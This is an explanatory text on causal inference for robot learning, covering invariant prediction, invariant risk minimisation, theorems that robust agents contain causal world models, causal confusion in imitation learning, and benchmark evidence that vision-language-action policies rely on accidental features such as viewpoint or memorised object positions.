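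This shows that correlations alone can sometimes reveal the direction of causation, but such methods have had only modest success in practice. Climenhaga and colleagues cite a comparison by Mooij and colleagues in which the best methods of this kind chose the right direction for 63 to 69 per cent of real data sets, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. Most of the methods also assume that there is no hidden common cause. In their own example from real data, which they present as an illustration, Climenhaga and colleagues correctly find that ocean depth affects water temperature. They start from 339,266 measurements, but each curve they compare contains only 10 to 30 of them.

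The resident keeps a perfectly regular timetable during the robot's first 20 days, so the data contain no noise that would let the robot separate the hour from her absence. The same problem arose with the computers that had a perfect link.

### Looking for what stays the same

Another approach uses records from several environments (sets of conditions that differ in some way) and looks for relationships that hold in all of them. For example, vacuuming wakes a sleeper on either shift.

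Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) turned this idea into a test in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*. Their program checks, for every set of candidate causes, whether the outcome depends on that set in the same way in every environment. It reports only the variables that appear in all the sets that pass. Suppose the robot starts the cleaner at random hours between midnight and noon during both shifts, and records the resident's state just before each run.

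| Candidate causes of waking | Chance of waking, day shift | Chance of waking, night shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/12 | 4/12 | fails |
| Hour (at 03:00) | 1 | 0 | fails |
| Resident's state | 1 if asleep, otherwise 0 | 1 if asleep, otherwise 0 | passes |
| Hour and state | 1 if asleep, otherwise 0 | 1 if asleep, otherwise 0 | passes |

The resident's state is the only variable in both passing sets, so the method identifies it as the cause. If the environments don't alter the outcome directly and no hidden common cause interferes, the method will rarely identify a false cause, but it may identify none. For example, if the robot had run at random over all 24 hours, the chance of waking the resident would have been 8/24 on both shifts. The empty set would then have passed too. No variable would have been in every passing set, so the method would have identified no cause.

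Trying every set is impractical for camera images, where a single pixel means little. Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), trains a network to find suitable features instead. Gershman, in *Lecture 15*, a lecture on causality and generalisation, uses a small calculation to show why ordinary training may need this help. His variables are a cause, a target to predict and an effect of the target. In household terms, these might be how tired the resident is, how long she sleeps, and the reading of a sensor under her mattress, all measured from their averages. If sleep is tiredness plus noise of variance v, and the reading is sleep plus noise of variance m, the most accurate prediction is:

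sleep = m / (v + m) × tiredness + v / (v + m) × reading

With v = 1 and a good sensor (m = 0.1), the weights are 0.09 for tiredness and 0.91 for the reading. The average squared error is 0.09, compared with 1 for a prediction from tiredness alone. More data of the same kind would only confirm these weights. But if the sensor wears out and m rises to 10, the same weights give an error of 8.3, while tiredness alone still gives 1.

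Arjovsky and colleagues' objective contains features Φ, a predictor w that uses them, and the average error Rₑ in each environment e:

minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over all e, subject to w being the best predictor for Φ in every single e

A new sensor and a worn one can serve as two environments. If Φ includes the reading, the best weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment and 0.91 and 0.09 in the other, so no single w satisfies the condition. If Φ contains only tiredness, the best weight is 1 in both. The method therefore drops the reading. This makes its predictions worse in a home with a working mattress sensor, where the reading is by far the better guide to sleep.

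The method also depends heavily on how the environments differ. Suppose the sensor is new in both, and only the spread of the resident's tiredness changes. Gershman's formula does not include that spread, so the weights 0.09 and 0.91 are best in both environments, and the method keeps the reading in the rule. Similarly, summer and winter records from the shift worker's house would not help if she worked days in both seasons.

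Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) found more serious problems with the method in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Even in simple linear problems, it can fail unless there are more environments than accidental features, because training can combine several accidental features so that their changes cancel out. With more complicated networks, a solution can almost satisfy the method's condition during training and still behave like an ordinarily trained network in unfamiliar environments. A house has many accidental features, including the hour, the weekday and the light, but 28 days of the shift worker's life supply only two environments.

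Later results were also unfavorable. Exact solutions are hard to compute, so in practice people replace the condition with a penalty. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues (2021) constructed simple problems in which this version does worse in new environments than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's four inventors, reports that the method had no clear advantage over carefully tuned ordinary training on image tests. These results don't refute the principle that causal relations hold across environments, but they show that adding a penalty to a program's training doesn't reliably find those relations.

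### What a robot that adapts must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that if a robot copes with enough changed conditions, by whatever method, its behaviour must contain an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. They note that the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is reputed to prove something similar, shows only that some best controller responds to the state of the system in a fixed, possibly trivial, way.

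Their theorem concerns a robot's policy, the function that chooses its action from what it observes. Regret is how far the policy's average result falls below the best possible. If a robot has zero regret under every change in a large family, its choices determine the full causal graph and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that affects the result. If regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may miss weak arrows. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to work out a good policy.

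The proof recovers the model from the points at which the robot changes its mind. For example, a robot has to decide whether to lay out a blanket. A blanket scores +1 if the room is cold and −1 if it is warm, and no blanket scores 0. We want to know p, the chance that the room is cold if someone opens the window. We tell the robot that with probability q someone will open the window, and otherwise someone will force the room to be warm. The average score for laying out the blanket is:

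q × (2p − 1) + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2pq − 1

A robot with zero regret starts laying out the blanket when q passes 1/(2p). If it switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.8. A similar question with the window closed, this time mixed with a forced cold room, might give 0.2. We would then know that there is a causal path from the window to the cold, without looking inside the robot or measuring the room. We can recover the rest of the graph by repeating this one variable at a time, working back from the score.

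The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The robot must handle mixtures of changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't see. Its best choice must depend on conditions, and its action must not alter the conditions that determine its score. Bringing someone a blanket meets this last requirement, but vacuuming does not if it wakes people. The theorem also has exceptions for finely balanced probabilities, much as faithfulness does. Richens and Everitt assume that the robot knows what has changed. Since this makes its task easier, a robot that copes without being told must have learned at least as much.

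If a method could guarantee good behaviour under all these changes, we could recover the causal graph from its training data by running the method on that data and querying the result. But when two graphs are Markov equivalent and nothing else in the data separates them, no method can recover the right one. So no method can guarantee good behaviour under all these changes from such data, however large the network or long the record. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions.

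Other researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings, which brings in the vacuum cleaner. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered new goals in an unchanged environment. They showed that an agent's choices reveal the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

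√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ limits how far its success rate falls below the best possible. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.11. Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a model.

A robot also needs less causal knowledge to cope with new goals than with new conditions. In an unchanged house, it could plan any errand without knowing whether absence causes quiet or quiet causes absence, as long as it could predict what followed each of its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result about goals to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent receives a description of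 its task or of what has changed. Any knowledge the agent has of the world must then be in its memory of what it has seen and done. This is closer to the position of a home robot when a resident falls ill.

These theorems show that someone could reconstruct a causal model from a robot's choices, not that the robot plans with the model or stores it as a graph. As Richens and Everitt acknowledge, they also don't show that training on many tasks will produce a causal model, because the data may not determine one. A robot that handles only a change of shift could do so with only a small part of the graph, and a robot that relearns its rule after waking the resident eight times may have no causal model. Richens and Everitt's result also doesn't cover changes that add new variables, such as a second person moving in.

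## How does a robot that copies people pick up the wrong cue?

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the recording is a list that pairs the sensor readings at each moment with the demonstrator's action. A program adjusts the policy until it predicts the action from the sensor readings, much as it might learn to label photographs. Engineers have used the method since at least 1964, and it needs neither trial runs nor a way to score the robot's behaviour.

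A robot's actions affect what its sensors register next, whereas a program that labels photographs doesn't change the photographs. The recorded observations all follow from the demonstrator's earlier actions, but once the robot is working, what it observes follows from its own. Behavioural cloning therefore nearly always involves some distribution shift, and a cue that predicted the demonstrator's actions can stop working as soon as the robot takes over.

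### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined car. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded driving well, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The network that sees the dashboard has learned to brake when the light is on. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a network relies on something correlated with the demonstrator's action instead of what caused the action.

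Training rewards the mistake because the false rule fits the recording almost perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that the recording has 10 frames a second, the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. That is 2 frames in every 600, an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. On the road, the light starts off and comes on only after the policy brakes. Since the policy brakes only when the light is on, it never brakes.

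The difference between seeing and doing is large here. When the light is on, the driver is braking in 29 frames out of 30. If somebody switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would be braking in only 30 frames out of 600:

- P(braking | light on) = 29/30 = 0.97
- P(braking | do(light on)) = 30/600 = 0.05

In the shift worker's house, the sound of the vacuum cleaner could be a misleading cue, like the light. In a minute-by-minute recording of a person vacuuming, the noise would predict the vacuuming almost perfectly, but a robot that waited for the noise before vacuuming would never start.

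### When more information makes a policy worse

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), moving a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs that had already learned the tasks by trial and reward. Each task had two versions, one that included the demonstrator's previous action in the observation and one that left it out. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. It plays the same role as the brake light, because it usually resembles the current action without causing it.

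The extra information lowered the average score from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong, from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown, and from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro. Policies without it approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, but those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did.

Testing the policy on demonstrations kept out of training, as developers often do, would have missed the problem. In Pong, the policy with the extra number predicted those demonstrations better than the policy without it, but played worse.

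De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving test by Wang and colleagues (2019) in the realistic-looking video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's recent positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them. But when the two policies drove, the one given past positions covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, by 5.7 either way for the policy with past positions and 2.6 for the other. The test is good evidence that past positions made the driving worse, but Wang and colleagues did not examine whether causal confusion was the reason.

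Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, also dispute the name. Like Spencer and colleagues, they object that these examples contain no hidden confounder, because the learner observes everything that influenced the demonstrator. They see only a severe distribution shift. The objection matters in practice because a recording that shows both the pedestrian and the light contains some frames that separate the two, those in which the pedestrian has appeared but the light is still off. The invented recording has one such frame a minute. Whereas the clock rule and the presence rule never disagreed in the day-shift records, more driving would supply more of these frames. This fits the finding that some of the confused policies improved with many more demonstrations.

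### Searching for the right inputs

Masking the dashboard works if someone already knows that the light is misleading. De Haan and colleagues wanted the program to identify misleading inputs itself. They could not use the standard methods that infer a causal graph from statistical independences, because those methods assume faithfulness. Driving records often violate this assumption because an input follows exactly from the previous view and the previous action. Once the program accounts for those, the input looks irrelevant even if the driver acts on it.

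Their own method starts from a list of candidate graphs. If the observation consists of n quantities, each one either influences the demonstrator's action or does not, so there are 2ⁿ candidates. A string G of n ones and zeros describes each graph. One network covers them all:

action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the observation, and ⊙ multiplies it by G entry by entry, so a zero in G blanks out the corresponding quantity in X. The network also receives G, which lets it distinguish a blanked quantity from one that happens to be zero. During training, the program draws G at random. Afterwards, changing G switches the same network from one graph's policy to another's.

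The program then needs new evidence to choose among the graphs. One way to get it is through trial runs:

1. Draw a graph, at first at random.
2. Perform the whole task with that graph's policy and record the total score.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the ones and zeros in G.
4. Draw the next graph, favouring those with high predicted scores, and repeat.

Suppose the car has only two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, and a run scores 1 if the car stops in time and 0 if it doesn't. The policy scores 1 if it uses only the pedestrian, and 0 if it uses only the light, both inputs or neither. Over these four graphs, the regression gives the pedestrian a weight of +0.5 and the light a weight of −0.5, so the program keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion graphs, but the regression still needs only 30 weights and a constant.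 It needs so few because it assumes that each input helps or hurts by the same amount whatever other inputs the policy uses.

The other way is to ask the demonstrator. The program runs a mixture of the policies and picks out the situations in which the graphs lead to the most different actions. The demonstrator says what they would do in those situations, and the program then gives more weight to the graphs whose actions match the answers. For the car, a useful question would be what to do when there is a pedestrian ahead and the light is off.

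On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to find the correct graph and recover most of the lost performance. Asking the demonstrator questions also identified the correct graph in both tasks, although the final scores were somewhat lower. DAgger, an established method in which an expert corrects the policy in the situations its own actions lead to, needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar scores.

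For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 numbers. They then allowed 1,000 trial runs.

| Policy, using the 30 numbers | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous action not on screen | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Previous action on screen | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Previous action on screen, after the search | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
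| Random blanking in training, no search | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

The search recovered nearly all of the loss in Pong, about half in Enduro, and more than the full loss in UpNDown. Random blanking without a search helped only in UpNDown. To see what the search had rejected in Pong, de Haan and colleagues varied the rejected numbers and turned the result back into a picture. The digit in the corner changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were. Asking the demonstrator did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for the score.

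These tasks are simulations in which the researchers planted a misleading cue, and a failed run does no harm. A search for the right braking policy would include runs with the policy that never brakes.

### Repeating the last action

A brake light reveals a single past action, but a policy that receives a series of past frames can infer many. This leads to a related failure that Wen and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem. Suppose a driver changes her action once every 50 frames on average. The rule "do the same as in the previous frame" then predicts her action correctly 98 per cent of the time without any information about the road.

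Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, calls the result latching. A driving policy starts to turn, treats the turn as the best predictor of its next action, and drives in circles. Copying the previous action was usually safe during training, when that action was always the expert's, but in use the previous action is the policy's own, so copying it repeats any mistake.

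Removing the history can prevent latching, but some tasks need the history. In Swamy's example, the car's sensors miss a stop sign that the human driver saw. A policy with a memory could infer that it should stop from the other cars slowing down over several moments. It doesn't have this evidence at the start, so it will probably make some early mistakes, which a copying policy then repeats.

Swamy describes a remedy called on-policy training. The policy performs the task during training, and the program compares its whole runs, rather than single actions, with the expert's. This exposes the policy to the consequences of its own mistakes before anyone relies on it. Swamy and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions on what the history reveals, such training is necessary and sufficient to imitate the expert successfully.

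De Haan and colleagues' results support the idea. The researchers also tested GAIL, an existing on-policy method that trains a policy until another network can't distinguish its runs from the demonstrations. On Hopper, adding the previous action to the observation made no significant difference to GAIL, but GAIL took about 1,500 runs to match what the researchers' graph search achieved in tens of runs.

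### Copying the wind

Sometimes the recording leaves out something that affected the demonstrated actions. Swamy and colleagues consider a person flying a quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, in a persistent wind. The pilot means to fly straight, but gusts push the craft off course, so the recording shows it swerving. A policy that copies the recording reproduces the drift as if the pilot had intended it, and in the same wind it strays further than the pilot did. Something similar can happen when a driver's brakes stick, or when a person steers a robot while an assistance program alters the commands.

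A short regression shows the problem. Let s be the craft's distance to the right of its line and a its sideways movement in one time step. The pilot corrects half the distance at each step, and each gust u pushes the craft for two steps in a row:

aₜ = −0.5 sₜ + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ

The gusts are independent of one another and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The recording contains the positions and the actual movements, but not the gusts or the pilot's intentions.

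Behavioural cloning fits a line that predicts a from s. The gust uₜ₋₁ affects both. It moved the craft in the previous step, so it is part of the position sₜ, and it is still pushing, so it is also part of the movement aₜ. With these numbers, its covariance with the position is 1 and the variance of the position is 4. The slope of the line is therefore:

Cov(aₜ, sₜ) / Var(sₜ) = −0.5 + Cov(uₜ₋₁, sₜ) / Var(sₜ) = −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25

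The cloned policy corrects a quarter of the distance where the pilot corrected half. When the craft is 2 metres to the right, the pilot steers 1 metre back. But the craft is often there because of a gust to the right that is still blowing, so the wind pushes it another half metre to the right on average, and the average recorded movement is only half a metre back. Averaging more flights would only give a more precise estimate of that half metre, because the gusts don't average out at a given position. If the cloned policy then flies in the same wind, the variance of its position is 8 instead of 4, so its typical distance from the line is 41 per cent greater than the pilot's.

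Swamy and colleagues correct the bias with an instrument, a tool from economics. An instrument is a variable that is related to the input, is independent of the hidden confounder, and affects the output only through the input. Economists often have to argue at length that a variable meets these conditions, but here the craft's previous position, sₜ₋₁, meets them because the craft was there before the gust uₜ₋₁ pushed it.

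The calculation has two parts. On average, the craft's current position is 0.75 times its previous position, and its current movement is −0.375 times its previous position. Neither figure contains the shared gust. Dividing one by the other gives the pilot's true rule:

−0.375 / 0.75 = −0.5

Real policies are rarely linear, so Swamy and colleagues built two methods for neural networks. DoubIL first clones the demonstrations in the ordinary way, which produces a flawed policy. It then runs that policy in a simulator to generate a new next state from each recorded state, pairs each new state with the action the demonstrator took next, and clones again. The new state contains different gusts, so it no longer shares a gust with the recorded action. ResiduIL, which needs no simulator, trains a second network that uses the previous state to predict the gap between the recorded action and the policy's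 action. It adjusts the policy until that gap is no longer predictable.

In tests on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, the experts were programs and the artificial noise carried over from one step to the next. Both methods imitated the expert more closely than behavioural cloning did, and with enough data they nearly matched the expert's performance on the walking robots. Comparing the cloned policy with the corrected one also gives a test for hidden noise. In the wind example, the cloned policy moves half a metre back from 2 metres and the corrected policy moves 1 metre back, and the difference is the average gust at that position. A large difference that persists with plenty of data is a sign that something unrecorded affected the demonstrations.

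The method requires a limit on how long each disturbance lasts. If a gust blows for five steps, the instrument has to be a position from at least four steps back, which says less about where the craft is now. In the example, the previous position predicts 0.75 of itself in the current one, but a position from four steps back predicts only about 0.09. Swamy and colleagues' bound on how far the policy can fall short of the expert grows as the instrument weakens:

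shortfall ≤ c κ ε T²

T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the error that remains after training, and c depends on the shape of the noise. κ is 1 for a perfect instrument and increases as the instrument gets weaker.

The method also assumes that the noise is added to the pilot's action. This assumption fails when the pilot feels the wind and steers against it, because the hidden wind then influences the pilot's decisions too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) offers a framework for both cases. Swamy and colleagues' problem is the special case in which the expert responds to none of the hidden influences.

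### Ignoring the other cubes

De Haan and colleagues compressed each Atari image into a few meaningful numbers, but this is hard to do with a robot arm's camera images of a cluttered scene. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the graph search directly to features from an ordinary image network. Its method, Causal-ACT, adds the search to the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a policy that turns camera images and joint positions into short sequences of movements.

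Chen and colleagues proved that the rule leading from the true causes to the action remains well defined even if some input features influence others. De Haan and colleagues had required the features to be independent of one another. The proof doesn't guarantee that a search will find the true causes. The image network produces 153,600 features, so there are 2 to the power of 153,600 possible graphs, and Chen and colleagues list the size of this search space as a limitation.

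Chen and colleagues tested the policy in one simulated task, in which a robot picks up a red cube with its right arm and passes it to its left. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places. For the main test, they removed those six cubes. They trained each policy three times and ran each copy 50 times.

| Policy | Transfer completed, other cubes present (%) | Transfer completed, other cubes removed (%) |
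|---|---|---|
| ACT | 89 | 23 |
| Causal-ACT | 96 | 82 |
| Causal-ACT with a random graph | not reported | 48 |

Without the other cubes, ACT still touched the red cube in 87 per cent of runs, but lifted it in only 54 per cent and passed it across in 23 per cent. Causal-ACT's performance fell much less. Training with a random graph also beat ACT, by 25 percentage points, which suggests that about two-fifths of the improvement came from blanking features during training and the rest from the search.

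Trial runs in the training scene might not help the search distinguish a graph that uses the other cubes from one that ignores them, because the two can succeed equally often there. Trials in a changed scene can distinguish them, but someone has to anticipate what might change.

Domain randomisation, a standard alternative that trains a policy on deliberately varied scenes, also requires this. Chen and colleagues trained ACT with one to six other cubes in varying colours and positions. When training scenes with few other cubes were as common as those with many, ACT completed 91 per cent of transfers in the scene without them, more than Causal-ACT. When training scenes always had six, it completed 34 per cent. Causal-ACT had the advantage of needing no additional demonstrations. The experiment used a fairly small policy and scripted demonstrations of a single task, so it does not show to what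 extent larger policies with more varied training depend on such features.

### A compass that the wind disturbs

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) combines several of these difficulties: the expert has information that the learner lacks, a hidden disturbance affects the task, and the learner has a sensor that predicts the expert's actions for the wrong reason. In the main example, a four-legged robot called the ant walks through a simulated maze in a hidden wind. The expert knows which way its body is facing. The learner has only a compass, and the wind disturbs its reading.

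In the causal graph, two arrows meet at the compass:

body direction → compass ← wind

Body direction and wind therefore become related once the compass reading is known, as the hour and the work shift did once we knew the resident was asleep. Body direction affects how the expert turns, and the wind affects whether the ant reaches its goal. A policy that uses the compass learns a link between turning and wind that holds only for the winds in the demonstrations. In other winds, the policy steers the ant into walls.

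Tagor and colleagues choose the learner's inputs with a rule called the sequential π-backdoor criterion. For each action, they look for a set of observed variables that blocks every connection between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. For the ant, this set includes variables such as position, joint angles and velocities, but not the compass. Over a task of 1,000 steps, the list of past observations would keep growing, so they assume that no influence reaches directly across more than a few steps and that the graph repeats over time. They can then solve a short stretch and reuse the answer throughout.

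They pass the selected inputs to existing imitation methods. One is IQ-Learn, which searches for a way of valuing actions that makes the expert's behaviour sensible, and also learns from the policy's own runs. The resulting Causal IQ-Learn has the same network design and settings as ordinary IQ-Learn. A second set of tasks uses a simulated humanoid, with hidden earth tremors in place of the wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal after the disturbances had changed.

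| Task | Expert | Causal IQ-Learn | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 19.1 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 46.08 | 41.33 | 0.60 |

Tagor and colleagues report average success of 89.7 per cent for Causal IQ-Learn and 1.3 per cent for the ordinary version. These are shares of the expert's success, so the causal version actually reached the goal in about 41 per cent of runs:

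41.33 / 46.08 = 89.7 per cent

0.60 / 46.08 = 1.3 per cent

Averaging before dividing also gives more weight to the tasks the expert was good at. If we divide for each task first and then average the four results, Causal IQ-Learn reaches 75 per cent of the expert's success. It did about as well as the expert with the ant and clearly worse with the humanoid.

The choice of inputs also raised plain behavioural cloning from 5.6 to 73.8 per cent of the expert's success. In long mazes, the cloned policy still drifted away from the demonstrated routes and could not get back. However, the causal versions also had the advantage of receiving several recent steps, while the ordinary versions received only the current one. Tagor and colleagues found that most of the causal methods did much worse without those extra steps, so the missing compass may not explain the whole difference.

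The causal versions also did not discover that the compass was misleading. Tagor and colleagues designed the tasks and supplied the causal graph, so their results show how much correct causal knowledge helps once someone has it. They acknowledge that a graph with a missing arrow could lead to the wrong inputs and a biased policy. A real robot would have to get that knowledge from somewhere else, such as a demonstrator who marks what matters in a scene.

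Ordinary testing would not have revealed the wrong cue. As long as the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the versions with the compass scored about as well as the causal ones, and sometimes better, because the compass helped predict what the expert would do.

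## Do today's large robot policies still rely on accidental features?

Large robot policies still often rely on accidental features. In simulated tests from 2025 and 2026, policies that completed more than 90% of tasks under familiar conditions often failed when researchers moved an object or the camera. Newer models handle many of these changes better, but not all.

Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on web images and text, train it to imitate many robot demonstrations, and then fine-tune it on the tasks they want. This is still imitation learning, only on a larger scale, so a policy can still pick up a misleading cue, as the imagined car did with its brake light.

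### How pooling ties a task to a place

The best-known open pool of demonstrations, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million recorded episodes from many projects. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 of its datasets. Each covered a narrow range of scenes and hardly overlapped visually with the others. A network can therefore identify the dataset from the image and infer the task from that. When the researchers told three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different dataset.

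Xing and colleagues measure the tie between task and viewpoint on a scale from 0, where they are unrelated, to 1, where each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, the value is:

4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each laboratory films one task from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the tie is 1. If each films four tasks from four viewpoints in every combination, each laboratory's tasks contribute 2 bits and its viewpoints another 2, so C is 8 and the tie falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still identifies the laboratory, which rules out half of the tasks.

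Overlap between laboratories weakens this clue. If two laboratories each have their own task and viewpoint, and both then spend half their time on a shared third task, the tie between viewpoint and task falls from 1 to 0.4 because each viewpoint now appears with two tasks.

Xing and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. The policy succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials and often carried out the task originally filmed from that viewpoint. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75 per cent and the policy stopped doing the wrong task. When they instead used computer-generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint, success rose from 20 to 55 per cent.

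More varied training data can also make a policy perform worse. In a simulated experiment, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, but no two tasks shared a viewpoint. Success with new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero, because the extra viewpoints had created more accidental links between viewpoint and task.

Whether a policy takes the shortcut also depends on the model, not just the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained seven models on the same two simulated tasks, again with a different viewpoint for each task. One small model, SmolVLA, never followed the viewpoint. Replacing its vision-language network with others generally made it more likely to do so, and choosing a network with better general test scores did not help. This fits the earlier point that which of several equally predictive features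 a program uses depends on how easily it can extract them.

### Changing one thing at a time

Developers commonly test large robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to notice. A policy can therefore score well by replaying what it learned.

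Zhou and colleagues made larger changes and tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5. All three had scored above 90 per cent on the standard test, but they almost always failed when objects changed places or the task changed slightly. π0.5 did best, succeeding in 38 per cent of trials on one group of tasks after objects had moved. In individual trials, a policy told to pick up the salad dressing reached for the dressing's usual place after the researchers had removed it, and grasped a can of soup they had put there instead. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

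*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven aspects of the same tasks and tested ten models. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for five of the models under five of the changes.

| Model | No change | Camera moved | Robot starts in new pose | Instruction reworded | New background | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
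| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 34.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT's good score with reworded instructions is misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave the model no instruction, it did about as well as before on one of the four task groups. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, it nearly always failed and tended to fetch the original object. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same weakness in other models, and finds that seeing objects from the training tasks makes them revert to the movements they learned.

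A policy's success rate can fall for reasons other than a spurious rule. Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, so even a policy that attends only to the right object may misjudge the distance. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance to seven models, and success fell from between 79 and 97 per cent to between 40 and 63 per cent. But the disturbances included blurred images, delayed commands and faulty position sensors, which would also hinder a robot with perfect causal knowledge. Blocking part of the view was the most harmful on average, while adding an irrelevant object was among the least harmful.

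Newer models score better on *LIBERO-Plus*. In 2025, π0 completed 53.6 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for its own model and 85.7 per cent for π0.5. Differences in fine-tuning may explain part of the improvement over π0, but it is too large to dismiss. However, these averages depend on which changes the test includes, and π0.5 looks weaker in the tests below.

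### Where the arm goes

Success rates show that a policy failed but not which rule it followed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, instead recorded where the gripper first closed. They first swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of six models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's original position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

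The swap can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, because either could send it there. The researchers therefore kept the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. A policy that follows the scene should go where the scene's original task took it. A policy that has memorised a place for each object name should go where the requested object stood in that object's own training scene. Only a policy that looks for the object should reach it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene, and the three π models mostly went to the memorised place. SmolVLA had resisted the viewpoint cue in the test by Gerigk and colleagues, so resisting one accidental feature doesn't mean a model resists others.

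In π0.5, the part of the network that links object names to the image did locate the moved object. Zhang and colleagues cut connections inside the network to test whether this information reached the arm. This is a causal intervention on the network itself. Under the stricter count they used, the unaltered model made 29 successful reaches in 200 trials.

- Without the route from the instruction through the image to the action, the model made 0 successful reaches.
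- Without the direct route from the instruction to the action, it made 64.

The model was therefore using what it saw, but the memorised place usually overrode it. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials after the direct route was cut. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so success on the standard test doesn't show which one the model used.

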